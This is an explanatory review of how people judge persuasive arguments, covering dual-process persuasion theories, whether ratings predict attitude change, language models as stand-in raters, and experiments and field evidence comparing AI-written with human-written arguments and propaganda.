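# How people judge AI-written persuasive arguments, and how presentation changes the verdict

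## Concepts and theories of how people judge arguments

An AI-written persuasive argument is a text, script or advert that a language model (a computer program that produces text) writes to win people over to a position or a course of action. Researchers in psychology, communication and political science study such arguments mainly through experiments, in which they show people an argument, often alongside one by a human writer, and record the response. Some researchers ask people to rate the argument, some measure opinions on the issue before and after, and a few count signatures or donations. The concepts behind this work come from the social psychology of persuasion. Both these concepts and the two theories that researchers often use to explain the results are decades older than the AI systems.

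Someone might argue that a town should lower the speed limit on its residential streets from 50 to 30 km/h because pedestrians more often survive a collision at the lower speed and drivers lose only a minute or two per trip. One group of people could read this argument as plain text. A second group could read the same sentences on a designed web page, next to a bar chart of survival rates. A third group could watch a video in which a woman in a doctor's coat speaks the sentences to camera.

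All three groups get the same conclusion and the same two reasons, but their verdicts could differ. Readers of the web page might rate the reasoning higher because a chart looks like research, or because the chart contains survival figures that the plain text leaves out. A careful experiment has to separate these two explanations. People watching the video might trust the doctor. They might also suspect that a computer generated her, or lose track of the second reason because they can't easily go back to it. They may well enjoy their version more than the other groups enjoy theirs without agreeing more with the conclusion.

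### Five outcomes, and soundness

The outcomes need separate names because of that last possibility. Perceived argument quality is how strong or well reasoned people say an argument is. Perceived persuasiveness is how convincing they say it is, for themselves or for others. For example, a woman who opposes the lower limit can still think the doctor would persuade her neighbours. Belief that the content is genuine is about the material's origin, such as whether people think the doctor exists or the chart plots real data.

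Attitude change is a shift in how much a person says they agree with a claim. Researchers measure it by comparing people's agreement before and after they see a message, or by comparing them with a group that never saw it. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) uses "attitude" for a person's general evaluation of people, objects or issues, and "persuasion" for any change in that evaluation that results from exposure to a communication. By this definition, an argument that a reader rates highly has persuaded them only if their attitude also changed. How well ratings predict attitude change is a separate question with its own evidence.

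A change in attitude may not change behaviour. Petty (2020), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model*, lists attitudes as one of four influences on behaviour, along with norms, habits and skills. A driver who now favours the lower limit may keep driving at 50 out of habit.

All five outcomes are facts about an audience, whereas soundness is a property of the argument. An argument is sound if its claims are true and support its conclusion, whatever anybody thinks of it. If the survival figures were false, the argument would be unsound even if everyone in the three groups rated it highly, changed their minds and signed a petition. Genuineness doesn't determine soundness either, since a real doctor can give a bad argument and a synthetic one can read out a good one.

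### When people think hard and when they take shortcuts

By the late 1970s, persuasion researchers had run many experiments but agreed little about what the results meant. Petty and Cacioppo describe a literature in which nearly every variable increased persuasion in some situations, had no effect in others and reduced it in still others. Even an expert source sometimes made a message less persuasive.

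Their explanation, the elaboration likelihood model, starts from how carefully a person thinks about the information relevant to an issue, which they call "elaboration." Elaboration runs along a continuum, from no thought at all to weighing every argument and fitting it into what one already knows. Near the upper end, persuasion takes the central route, where the outcome depends on the merits of the arguments as the person sees them. Near the lower end, it takes the peripheral route, where a simple cue, such as an attractive or expert source, changes the person's attitude without much scrutiny of the arguments.

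People need both motivation and ability to think hard about an argument. Someone who drives through a town every day has a motive to study an argument about its speed limit. But even a motivated reader may rely on a cue, such as a doctor's white coat, if a child is shouting in the next room or the argument uses survival rates and she has never come across one before. Relying on cues is often reasonable, because nobody could scrutinise every message that arrives in a day. However, Petty and Cacioppo expect attitudes formed by thinking through the arguments (the central route) to last longer, resist counter-arguments better and predict behaviour better than attitudes based on cues.

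Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, makes a similar distinction and pays more attention to the shortcuts themselves. In systematic processing, people try to understand the arguments and judge whether they support the conclusion. In heuristic processing, people apply a simple rule learned from experience, such as that experts can usually be believed, or that people generally agree with those they like. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, describe a rule about the form of a message, that length implies strength. People could learn this rule if, in their experience, strong cases have tended to come with longer and more detailed arguments.

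Chaiken sees the choice between the two modes as a trade-off between effort and reliability. Rules take little effort, but a person who relies on them will sometimes accept a conclusion she would have rejected after examining the arguments, or reject one she would have accepted. In Chaiken's first experiment, undergraduates read an interview with a university administrator who either praised or insulted students, then gave two or six arguments for an unwelcome position, such as that people should sleep much less than eight hours. Students who expected a later discussion of the topic changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, and the administrator's likability made no difference to them. Students who expected to discuss something else were influenced by likability but not by the number of arguments. Chaiken also found support for the idea that opinion change lasts longer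 when it is based on content. She and her colleagues later added that both modes can operate at once, and that people may be trying to defend a position or make a good impression rather than get the answer right.

The two theories overlap heavily. In Petty and Cacioppo's, the claim most relevant to presentation is that the same cue can affect judgment in several ways. A viewer who is barely following uses the doctor's coat as a shortcut, reasoning that doctors know about injuries, so the lower limit is probably a good idea. If she is following closely, the coat may bias her thinking, so that she looks for reasons why the survival figures are right and passes over her doubts. She may also treat it as evidence, since a surgeon who operates on crash victims knows something relevant about survival, though hardly about traffic delays. The coat may also make her pay more attention, which helps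 a good argument and hurts a bad one. A cue can therefore raise agreement without fooling anybody, and a researcher can't tell from the rise alone which of these effects occurred.

### How an experiment isolates a cue

An experimenter can measure the effect of adding a chart to an argument by giving everyone the same text, randomly choosing who also sees the chart, and comparing the groups' answers. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics and everything else, so a difference in their answers comes from either the chart or chance. This comparison measures only what the chart adds to the text. To learn whether either version changed people's answers, the experimenter also needs a control group that answers the same questions without seeing any message.

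Keeping an argument's wording fixed while changing its presentation is difficult. If a chart contains survival figures, the plain text must contain them too, or the experiment tests the effect of extra information rather than layout. Video changes the face, voice and pace together, so researchers need an audio-only version before they can attribute an effect to the face. A line stating who or what wrote the argument is also a cue that researchers can vary in the same way.

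As an example of how to read the results, suppose 1,600 people take part, half of them residents of the town, and people within each half are randomly assigned to see the chart or not. Everyone rates their agreement with the lower limit on a scale from 0 to 100. Residents average 60 without the chart and 61 with it, while outsiders average 50 without it and 55 with it. Across everyone, the chart raises agreement by an average of 3 percentage points, where a percentage point is one point on such a scale.

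Another 1,600 people would give a slightly different number, so researchers report a confidence interval. If they repeated the experiment many times and calculated a 95% confidence interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true average difference. If individual answers have a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 25 points, the interval here runs from about 0.5 to 5.5 points. Because it excludes zero, luck is an unlikely explanation for the chart's lead.

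An interaction is a difference between two effects. The chart adds 1 point among residents, whom the issue affects, and 5 among outsiders, so the interaction is 4 points. The interval around that estimate runs from about −1 to 9, which includes zero and is twice as wide as the interval around the average effect, even though both come from the same people and answers. This is a common problem in the field because the dual-process theories are largely about interactions.

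### The 1981 experiment on personal relevance

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) looked for such interactions in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*. They told 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri that the new chancellor wanted policy recommendations, and that the psychology department was helping to rate recordings of these for broadcast quality. Each student heard one tape. On every tape, the same man argued that students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject to graduate.

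The researchers independently varied personal relevance, the source's expertise and the strength of the arguments. They told half the students that the changes would take effect the following year, and the other half that they would take effect in ten years. They attributed the tape either to a Carnegie commission led by a Princeton professor or to a class at a local high school. Strong tapes offered statistics, such as a recovery in test scores at universities that had introduced the exam. Weak tapes offered opinions and anecdotes, such as one about a friend of the author's who had taken a similar exam and now held a prestigious academic post.

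Petty and colleagues deliberately made both versions the same length, with eight arguments each. They point out that a student in Chaiken's experiment could have noticed that six arguments are more than two without thinking about any of them, so the number of arguments may itself have worked as a cue.

The table gives average attitudes towards the exam in standard units, where zero is the overall average and higher means more favourable. Students who heard no tape averaged −0.18.

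| Relevance and arguments | Expert source | Non-expert source |
|---|---|---|
| High relevance, strong arguments | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| High relevance, weak arguments | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| Low relevance, strong arguments | 0.40 | −0.12 |
| Low relevance, weak arguments | 0.25 | −0.64 |

When the exam would affect the students themselves, replacing weak arguments with strong ones changed attitudes by about 1.1 units on average, and changing the source from the high-school class to the commission changed them by about 0.1. When the exam was ten years off, the effects were about 0.3 for argument strength and 0.7 for the source. Personal relevance interacted significantly with both argument strength and source expertise, though the interaction with expertise was only just significant (p < .05).

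The comparison with the no-tape group is reported less often. Only two of the eight groups differed reliably from it, and both heard strong arguments under high relevance. At low relevance, students agreed more with the expert source than with the non-expert one, but this doesn't show that the expert source persuaded anyone, because part of the gap may come from students reacting against a weak case by high-schoolers. The no-tape group is also a shaky baseline; it had only 18 students, and the researchers surveyed them about two years later.

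People judge a speaker's expertise partly by the quality of the speaker's arguments. In a study by Petty and colleagues, students rated the quality of the strong arguments at 8.9 on an 11-point scale and the weak ones at 4.5, as intended. They also rated the speaker as more qualified when the arguments were strong (7.6) than when they were weak (4.9). This difference was larger than the one between speakers with high and low stated expertise (6.8 against 5.7).

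In 1983 Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann found a similar result using a magazine advert endorsed by either a celebrity or an ordinary person. According to Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, readers who expected to soon choose such a product responded to the advert's claims, while the rest responded mostly to the celebrity. The pattern isn't entirely dependable, though. *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, a dissertation, reports that earlier tests of whether personal relevance makes people process a message without bias "produced somewhat unstable results".

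### What made the strong arguments strong

The best-known objection to this research is that it defines "strong" arguments by how people react to them. O'Keefe (2003), in *Message Properties, Mediating States, and Manipulation Checks*, describes the procedure that Petty and Cacioppo recommend. One group of people rates a pool of arguments for persuasiveness. A second group reads messages built from the high-rated or the low-rated arguments and reports its thoughts. A message counts as strong if those thoughts are mostly favourable. This makes the finding that strong arguments persuade people who think about them close to true by definition. In an earlier book, O'Keefe compared it to the discovery that bachelors are unmarried. The procedure also gives writers no guidance beyond using arguments that people react well to.

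One answer is that the definition more or less guarantees only part of the result, that strong arguments win when people think hard. It implies nothing about the source, so the experiment could have failed to show that having a Princeton professor as the source mattered at low relevance and hardly at all at high relevance.

The pretests that sorted Petty and Cacioppo's arguments for the exam into strong and weak captured something besides popularity. In *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002), two judges assessed eighteen of the arguments using a checklist from argumentation theory, which includes questions such as whether another explanation of the evidence is plausible. The answers were favourable 90% of the time and unfavourable 3% of the time for the strong arguments, compared with 71% and 25% for the weak ones.

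In *The Role of Argument Quality in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, Areni and Lutz (1988) split argument quality into two parts: how likely the exam is to bring about a consequence, and how desirable that consequence is. Their participants saw a difference between the strong and weak arguments only in desirability. The two judges found differences in both, and *A Normative And Empirical Approach* concludes that the participants had missed the weaknesses in the link between exam and consequence, on which the soundness of the arguments depends. People may call an argument strong largely because they like the consequence it predicts.

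The judges' checklist also did not fully test soundness. One of the strong arguments cites a 31% rise in grades at Duke University after it introduced the exam. The judges answered that there was no reason to doubt the rise. That is a fair reading of the text, but it does not establish whether the rise happened.

### How large the effects of presentation usually are

O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, pooled the evidence on 30 choices, such as whether to add pictures, tell a story or use humour. They reanalysed 30 meta-analyses (statistical syntheses of many studies) covering 1,149 studies and about 280,000 participants. For each choice, they computed the average correlation, r, between the version people saw and how much it persuaded them. An r of zero means the choice made no difference.

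The median of these averages was about 0.10, which corresponds to a fifth of a standard deviation, or 5 percentage points in the speed-limit example. O'Keefe and Hoeken suspect that even this is too high, because studies with small effects may be less likely to be published.

They also computed prediction intervals. A confidence interval gives a plausible range for the average effect across studies, while a prediction interval gives a plausible range for the effect in the next single study, with its own message and audience. The two can differ greatly, as they do for five of the 30 choices.

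| Choice | Studies | Average r | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text with visuals vs text only | 20 | 0.06 | −0.02 to 0.13 | −0.24 to 0.34 |
| Faster vs slower speech | 44 | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.14 | −0.39 to 0.50 |
| Vivid vs pallid message | 37 | 0.15 | 0.09 to 0.21 | −0.17 to 0.44 |
| Strong vs weak arguments | 13 | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.27 | −0.08 to 0.44 |
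| More vs less evidence | 31 | 0.23 | 0.18 to 0.27 | 0.04 to 0.40 |

For 28 of the 30 choices, the prediction interval included both positive and negative values. Vividness helps on average, but the next vivid message could easily do worse than a dull version of the same message. If an experiment tests a cue on only one argument, its result may therefore apply to that argument and be weak evidence about the cue in general.

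O'Keefe and Hoeken also checked whether the averages hide conditions under which a cue works, as a defender of the dual-process theories would argue. Fifteen of the choices had enough studies to examine at least one condition, such as a type of audience or topic. For each of these choices, they took the largest average effect found under any single condition. The median of these effects was still only 0.13, and most of the prediction intervals included zero. They allow that subtler conditions, or combinations of several, might produce larger effects.

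These figures compare two versions of a message, so the difference can be close to zero even when both versions persuade people very well. The figures do affect how much trust to place in a single experiment, because detecting a correlation of 0.10 four times out of five takes about 780 participants, and the median study in the review had 161.

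## Whether ratings of persuasiveness predict changed minds

Some studies of AI-written arguments record only how convincing people find them, because ratings are the easiest measure to collect. They require neither a control group nor a question about people's views beforehand. Health campaigns use ratings for the same reason. A campaign with enough money to broadcast only two of its twenty candidate adverts can show all twenty to a few hundred people and keep the two they rate highest. Most of the research on whether this method works comes from health campaigns, and much of it concerns smoking.

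### How researchers collect ratings and calculate attitude change

A rating usually combines the answers to several questions. *Developing the Message Assessment Scale for Tobacco Prevention Campaigns* describes a set of six, in which people rate on a five-point scale how far they agree that an advert is powerful, meaningful, informative, convincing, worth remembering and able to capture their attention. Those six are about the advert, but other questions are about the viewer, such as whether the advert makes her want to stop smoking. Noar, Bell and colleagues (2018), in *Perceived Message Effectiveness Measures in Tobacco Education Campaigns*, found 126 measures in 75 studies, with questions that varied in content and in whom they were about.

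Ratings also depend on whom people have in mind. Dillard and Ye (2008), in *The Perceived Effectiveness of Persuasive Messages*, asked 155 students and 100 people from the wider community whom they were thinking of when they judged a message. Most thought of more than one person or group, and those who thought of more rated the message higher. A message might therefore score well partly because it brings many kinds of people to mind.

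Attitude change takes more work to measure. Suppose a driver's agreement with the 30 km/h speed limit goes from 40 to 48 after she reads the argument for it. Her shift is 8 points, but the argument may not have caused all of it. People's answers wander a little each time they answer a question, and some people try to give the answer they think the researcher wants. If readers rise by 8 points on average, and a control group that read nothing relevant rises by 2, researchers credit the argument with the remaining 6:

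effect of the message = average shift among readers − average shift in the control group

With random assignment, researchers can also skip the first question and compare only the two groups' final answers. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes an experiment in which more than 42,000 people in the UK discussed political issues with 19 language models. Their attitudes moved by about 10 points on a 0–100 scale relative to a control group.

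This subtraction works only for averages, because nobody can observe how one driver would have answered if she hadn't read the argument. The measured effect of a message therefore describes a group of people, while a rating comes from one person, and much of the dispute over ratings comes from this difference.

### The correlation between ratings and attitudes

In *The Relationship Between the Perceived and Actual Effectiveness of Persuasive Messages*, Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007) pooled 40 estimates of the correlation between how effective people thought a message was and their attitude, and found an average of .41.

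That figure includes a correction for attenuation. Random error in questionnaires makes two things look less closely related than they are, so researchers divide the raw correlation by the square root of the product of the two questionnaires' reliabilities. A questionnaire's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that isn't random error. With reliabilities of .85 and .80, for example, a raw correlation of .34 becomes .41. Squaring .41 gives about 0.17, so ratings and attitudes share about 17% of their variation.

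Dillard, Weber and Vail took this as support for using ratings to develop campaigns, although they said the ratings might be biased. The outcome they analysed was attitude rather than attitude change. Someone who has wanted a lower speed limit for years will probably like an argument for it and still favour the lower limit afterwards. Her responses strengthen the correlation even if the argument had no effect on her.

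### Why a correlation across people can't pick the better message

O'Keefe raised a more basic problem in 2019. Campaigners want to know which of two messages will persuade more, but a correlation across people shows only whether those who give higher ratings also shift more or end up more favourable. An invented example with three readers per message shows how the answers to these two questions can differ.

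| | Message A | Message B |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings by three readers | 4, 5, 6 | 3, 4, 5 |
| Shifts of the same readers, in points | 3, 4, 5 | 5, 6, 7 |
| Average rating | 5 | 4 |
| Average shift | 4 | 6 |

Within each message, each extra point of rating goes with an extra point of shift, a correlation of 1. But A has the higher average rating and B has the higher average shift, so a campaign that chose the better-rated message would run the one that shifts readers less. Pooling all six readers doesn't reveal this, because the correlation is still slightly positive, at 0.13. O'Keefe constructed an example with five people per message in which the pooled correlation is 0.94 and the higher-rated message still produces the smaller average shift.

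This can happen because a correlation depends only on how far each person is from the average. Adding 10 points to every B reader's shift would make B much more persuasive, but the correlation among those readers would stay at 1.

The arithmetic shows only that ratings can fail. In 2018 O'Keefe checked how often they identify the more persuasive of two messages, using 151 comparisons with data on both ratings and actual persuasiveness. The better-rated message was more persuasive in 58% of them, which was not significantly different from chance. In 35 studies where he could rank the messages by both rating and effect, the average correlation between the two rankings was −0.05, or effectively zero.

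If the 151 comparisons are independent, the 95% confidence interval around the 58% runs from about 50% to 66%. Ratings may well predict somewhat better than a coin toss, but a success rate of 75% looks very unlikely.

Noise in the measured effects probably explains some of the ratings' failures, but not most of them. Ratings might sometimes have picked the truly better message and been counted as wrong because the experiment got the order wrong. This matters more when the true differences are small, and O'Keefe and Hoeken found that differences between versions of a message usually are. Suppose two messages truly differ by a fifth of a standard deviation and a study divides 161 people between them (both typical figures from their review). The better message will come out ahead about 90% of the time, so even perfect ratings would match the experimental result only about 90% of the time. On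 these assumptions, an observed match rate of 58% means that ratings pick the truly better message about 60% of the time. If the true difference is half as large, they pick it about 67% of the time.

Experts seem to have similar trouble. *Predictive validity of evidence-based persuasion principles* reports a test of different ways to identify the more effective advert in a pair. Expert judgment was right 55% of the time, copy testing, in which consumers respond to adverts in advance, 59%, and scoring each advert on how closely it followed a list of persuasion principles, 75%. However, the test measured effectiveness by how well people remembered the advert the next day, and people can remember an advert without changing their minds.

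Measuring attitudes directly seems to be a much better shortcut. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (O'Keefe, 2021) examined 317 studies of 22 ways of varying a message and found that messages' relative effectiveness was very similar whether the outcome was attitudes, intentions or behaviour. Researchers can therefore learn a good deal about which message would collect more signatures by randomly assigning people to messages and measuring their attitudes.

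### Whether ratings cause persuasion, or the other way round

In *Does Perceived Message Effectiveness Cause Persuasion or Vice Versa?*, Dillard, Shen and Vail (2007) argue that if judging a message effective helps to persuade people, ratings are a valid early sign of how persuasive a message will be. To test whether the judgement comes before persuasion or after it, they analysed two surveys about fear appeals, with 202 and 204 participants, and two further studies with 140 and 237 participants and a total of 13 public service adverts. They used structural equation modelling, which expresses each causal order as a set of equations and compares how well the equations fit the observed correlations. The model in which the rating comes first fitted better in all four datasets. A fifth study, an experiment with 119 people and two adverts, also supported this order.

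Alternatively, people may rate a message highly because it has just changed their minds. A reader might finish the speed-limit argument, notice that she now leans towards the lower limit, and call the argument convincing for that reason. Four of the five studies rely on models fitted to correlations, which give indirect evidence of whether the rating or the change of mind came first.

Dillard, Shen and Vail think this reverse order would make ratings meaningless for campaign research. That seems too strong, because a rating could result from persuasion and still be a good sign of it, just as a fever is a good sign of an infection. But if people accurately reported how much a message had persuaded them, the better-rated message would usually be the more persuasive one, and O'Keefe's 58% suggests that it often isn't.

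O'Keefe suspects that the ratings largely reflect how people were already disposed before they saw the message. Smokers who are already close to quitting may find anti-smoking adverts persuasive and then quit, while committed smokers dismiss the same adverts and keep smoking. Ratings would then predict quitting even if the adverts had no effect. In several studies, smokers who rated anti-smoking adverts higher were more likely to have tried to quit before or to already have plans to quit. These findings fit his account, but they don't rule out some effect from the adverts.

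O'Keefe's objection holds even if Dillard and his co-authors are right about causal order. In the example with six readers, each person's shift equals her rating minus 1 if she read A, and her rating plus 2 if she read B. A higher rating could cause a larger shift, point for point, and B would still shift readers more, because it has a 3-point advantage that the ratings don't measure, which outweighs A's 1-point lead in ratings. The extra 3 points might come from a fact that readers absorb without finding the argument impressive.

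The best evidence that ratings predict changed minds comes from the National Communication Association's *Efficient Campaign Evaluation*, in which more than 1,000 adult smokers each watched four anti-smoking adverts from a pool of 100. The researchers scored each advert by averaging its viewers' ratings. People who happened to see higher-scoring adverts wanted more strongly to quit or cut down afterwards, even when the researchers accounted for how much each person had wanted to change beforehand. An advert had about 40 raters on average, so a viewer's own disposition had little influence on the scores of the adverts she saw.

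O'Keefe rightly objects that this kind of design can't isolate the effect of a single advert, because each person watched four before answering. But each person's four adverts were chosen at random, so the result is still evidence that groups of highly rated adverts do better than groups of poorly rated ones. It may also be compatible with his 58%, because ratings could be good enough to separate the best adverts in a pool of 100 from the worst and still be nearly useless for choosing between two of similar quality.

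A comparison between an AI-written argument and a human-written one is often closer to the second case. If readers rate the AI's argument slightly higher, that is weak evidence that it changes more minds.

### Whether language models can stand in for human raters

If language models could predict which arguments persuade people, researchers could test arguments without recruiting participants. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested whether models' judgments match people's. The study used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion with their reasons and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to replies that change their minds, so the forum has thousands of arguments, each with a verdict from the person it was meant to persuade.

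The researchers took 3,016 pairs of replies from these discussions. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had earned a delta. Eight models then read the replies one at a time. Each model played the original poster and decided whether the reply had changed "its" view.

The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

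kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Exactly half the replies had earned a delta, so random guesses would be right half the time, whatever share of them were yes. Kappa therefore equals twice the model's accuracy minus 1. It ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5, so the models were right about 54% to 59% of the time.

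The upper figure is close to O'Keefe's 58% for human ratings, but the tasks differ. O'Keefe asked whether average ratings identify the message with the larger average effect, while the models had to predict how one stranger responded, without knowing her values or background. The low kappas show that a model's verdict on a single reply is a poor substitute for the recipient's own. Another human reader might not have done much better, so the kappas don't show that models are worse raters than people. The models also never had to choose between the two replies in a pair, which would be closer to the choice a campaign faces.

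The models made similar numbers of mistakes but of different kinds. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite classified a failed reply as successful in 37.6% of all its judgments and a successful reply as failed in 8.0%. For GLM-4.7, these figures were 13.4% and 30.9%. The models still agreed with one another considerably more than any of them agreed with the human posters, so averaging several models' answers might remove less of the error than a researcher would hope.

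As with human raters, the models' answers depended on whom the question was about. When Chen and colleagues repeated the test but asked the models to predict, as outside observers, whether the reply had changed the poster's mind, all eight said yes less often. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite's two error rates nearly swapped, with the model wrongly saying yes in 8.6% of judgments and wrongly saying no in 38.2%. People tend to show the opposite bias, known as the third-person effect, in which they think persuasive messages influence others more than themselves.

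Models and people also responded to different features of a reply. Replies whose vocabulary differed more from the original post were more likely to persuade the human posters but less likely to persuade the models. Replies that relied only on emotion persuaded 42% of the humans and persuaded the models 24% of the time on average, but there were only about 60 such replies. A campaign that used these models to select arguments might therefore discard some of the new points that people respond to.

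The human verdicts are imperfect too. If a poster changed her mind only later in the same exchange, the first reply counts as a failure. A delta also doesn't distinguish a small concession from a complete reversal. The forum's users, moreover, have asked to be challenged. GPT-5.5, the most recent OpenAI model tested, did best, and Chen and colleagues leave open whether stronger models will close the gap.

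### From paid studies to ordinary life

Measuring attitude change directly avoids the problems with ratings, but it doesn't show how much a message would change people's minds outside the study. People in an experiment have agreed to read the argument or talk to the chatbot, usually for money, while people elsewhere can ignore it.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the experimental conditions explain why AI systems beat expert human persuaders in experiments yet seem to have little influence in politics. Participants volunteer their attention for long, informative conversations. He thinks their willingness to take part also suggests that they don't hold their views very strongly and that they trust the AI as a source by default. A canvasser on a doorstep has none of these advantages and first has to get the person's attention.

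Simon similarly argues that being persuasive is the "easy" part, getting someone's attention is difficult, and shifting a view they already hold is harder still. The experiments support his point about attention better than his point about existing views, since many participants presumably already had some view on the issue and still shifted it.

The most direct field evidence comes from the 2026 US midterm elections. Tadepalli cites one campaign that used AI chatbots to canvass voters by text message. Only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and 10–20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, which is 170 to 340 of every 100,000 voters.

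When few people reply, the average effect is small even if the effect on those who reply is large. If all 1,700 people who replied moved by 10 points, as in the experiment with 42,000 people, the average shift across the 100,000 would be 0.17 points. The real figure is probably lower, because most people who replied left early. But an hour is a long time to text about politics, and those few conversations could have had a substantial effect on the people in them. The response rate only measures attention, so it can't show whether their attitudes changed.

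Tadepalli's evidence from the election results is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts, and Republicans, who accounted for about 90% of the spending, lost badly. If the adverts had produced a late swing, he argues, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but in key races the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points. However, nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the adverts. Polls can also miss for many reasons, and a four-point error is large enough to hide a gain of half a point. Even if the adverts failed to change votes, that would be weak evidence about the conversations in the experiments that impress him most, because a chatbot can answer a voter's objections.

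He also points to covert influence operations run from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. In OpenAI's first report on such operations, none of the five scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation spreads to real audiences. Some operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. This supports the view that getting attention is the main obstacle, but we can learn little from it about how persuasive the posts would have been if people had read them. The report also dates from 2024, before the models that beat expert persuaders in experiments.

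The best reply to both writers is that people also ignore human persuaders' leaflets, phone calls and visits to the door. An AI system therefore doesn't need a captive audience to be worth using, only a lower cost per person persuaded. Simon himself cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, with the cost of reaching people included, language models would cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods. That would make AI a quarter to a half cheaper, a real advantage but a much smaller one than the low price of generating text suggests. The estimate is a projection rather than the result of a campaign.

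The reply is stronger when people start the conversation themselves. A voter who opens a chatbot to ask about a ballot measure is already paying attention, so failed adverts and unanswered texts are little guide to whether it will persuade her. For messages that arrive uninvited, a more informative test would randomly assign voters to receive texts from a chatbot, texts from a human volunteer or no texts, and then survey everyone, including the people who never replied.

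## How AI-written arguments compare with human-written ones

To test whether a language model writes more persuasively than a person, researchers can have both argue for the same claim and randomly give each reader one of the arguments without saying who wrote it. Readers can't question the writer, so they respond to the text alone. The results depend heavily on which human writers the researchers recruit and on whether they measure readers' attitudes or ask readers to rate the arguments.

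### Propaganda articles and GPT-3

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, describe an experiment from December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT's release. They took six short articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert propaganda campaigns from Iran or Russia. For each article, they gave OpenAI's GPT-3 one or two sentences containing the article's main point, plus three unrelated propaganda articles as examples of the style. GPT-3 then wrote three new articles on the same topic.

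The 8,221 American participants each read articles on two of the topics and said how far they agreed with a one-sentence summary of each article's thesis. One thesis was that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the wall on the US–Mexico border. Participants also gave their views on the other four topics without reading about them, and these answers served as the control.

| What people had read on the topic | Share who agreed with the thesis |
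|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3, all articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3, minus two articles that never stated the thesis | 45.6% |
| GPT-3, with an edited prompt | 46.4% |
| GPT-3, with an edited prompt, best article on each topic | 52.7% |

GPT-3's articles raised agreement by 19 percentage points, and the human-written originals raised it by 23. Most of this gap closed when a person either discarded the two of its 18 articles that missed the point or rewrote the prompt in better English. In both cases, the remaining difference was no longer statistically significant.

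The last row, in which GPT-3 beats the propagandists, deserves less weight. Goldstein and colleagues picked the best GPT-3 article on each topic based on readers' responses, and a propagandist would need to run a similar test to do the same. Picking the best article this way also favors articles that scored well by chance. The sample size implies roughly 400 readers per article, so the highest-scoring of three equally good articles would beat their average by about 2 points by chance. The originals didn't have this advantage because there was only one per topic.

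The original human-written articles were also a low benchmark. They contained typos and grammatical errors, only 52% of readers thought they were well written, and only 39% found them trustworthy. They still nearly doubled agreement with their theses, probably because most of the theses were factual claims that few readers had thought about before. Someone with no reason to doubt that the Saudis will help pay for a wall may simply believe it when they read it. Several of the theses were false or debatable, so the rise in agreement doesn't show that the articles were sound.

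### Policy arguments by ordinary writers

Views on well-known policies moved much less. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments run in late 2022 with 4,829 Americans. Participants rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading a message. A control group read about an unrelated topic, such as the history of skiing.

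In the first experiment, 50 crowdworkers who already supported a ban on smoking in public places wrote messages of at least 125 words arguing for it. The researchers promised $100 to whoever persuaded readers most. GPT-3 wrote another 50 messages from the same basic instructions. The second experiment repeated the comparison for a ban on assault weapons, using the slightly newer GPT-3.5.

On smoking, the AI messages raised support by 3.6 points relative to the control group, and the human messages raised it by 3.4. On assault weapons, the AI messages raised it by 1.8 points and the human messages by 2.4. Neither difference between AI and human messages was significant. The third experiment tested only AI messages, which raised support by 3.2 points across four other policies, including a carbon tax and paid parental leave.

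Averaging the two comparisons, weighted by their precision, puts AI about 0.3 points behind humans, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 points behind to 0.7 ahead. Humans could therefore still lead by a full point, which would matter because the effects themselves are only 2 to 4 points. But the data rule out a gap as large as a reader in 2022 might have expected between a text generator and a person trying to win $100.

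Bai and colleagues also tested human selection, more realistically than Goldstein and colleagues did. People looked at five AI messages and chose the one they thought most persuasive, without seeing any results. Across the two experiments, the chosen messages did 0.9 points better than randomly picked AI messages, and the interval (−0.01 to 1.88) just includes zero. This is roughly what we would expect if people recognise persuasive messages only slightly better than chance.

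In the second experiment, about 94% of those who read an AI message thought a human had written it, almost exactly the same share as for human messages. Readers still thought the AI messages came from someone better informed, more logical and less angry, and the human messages from someone more inclined to tell stories. The texts do differ in these ways. The AI messages almost never used "I", scored much higher on a software measure of analytic language, and averaged 237 words, compared with 200 for the human messages.

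It is less clear whether these impressions explain the persuasion. Walsh (2025), in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, reports that participants attributed the power of human appeals to narrative and personal experience and that of AI appeals to logic and facts, but the evidence for this is indirect. Participants rated each message's author, and Bai and colleagues then estimated how much of the attitude change was associated with each impression. They warn that this analysis can't establish causes. A reader might rate an author as logical because the message has already persuaded her.

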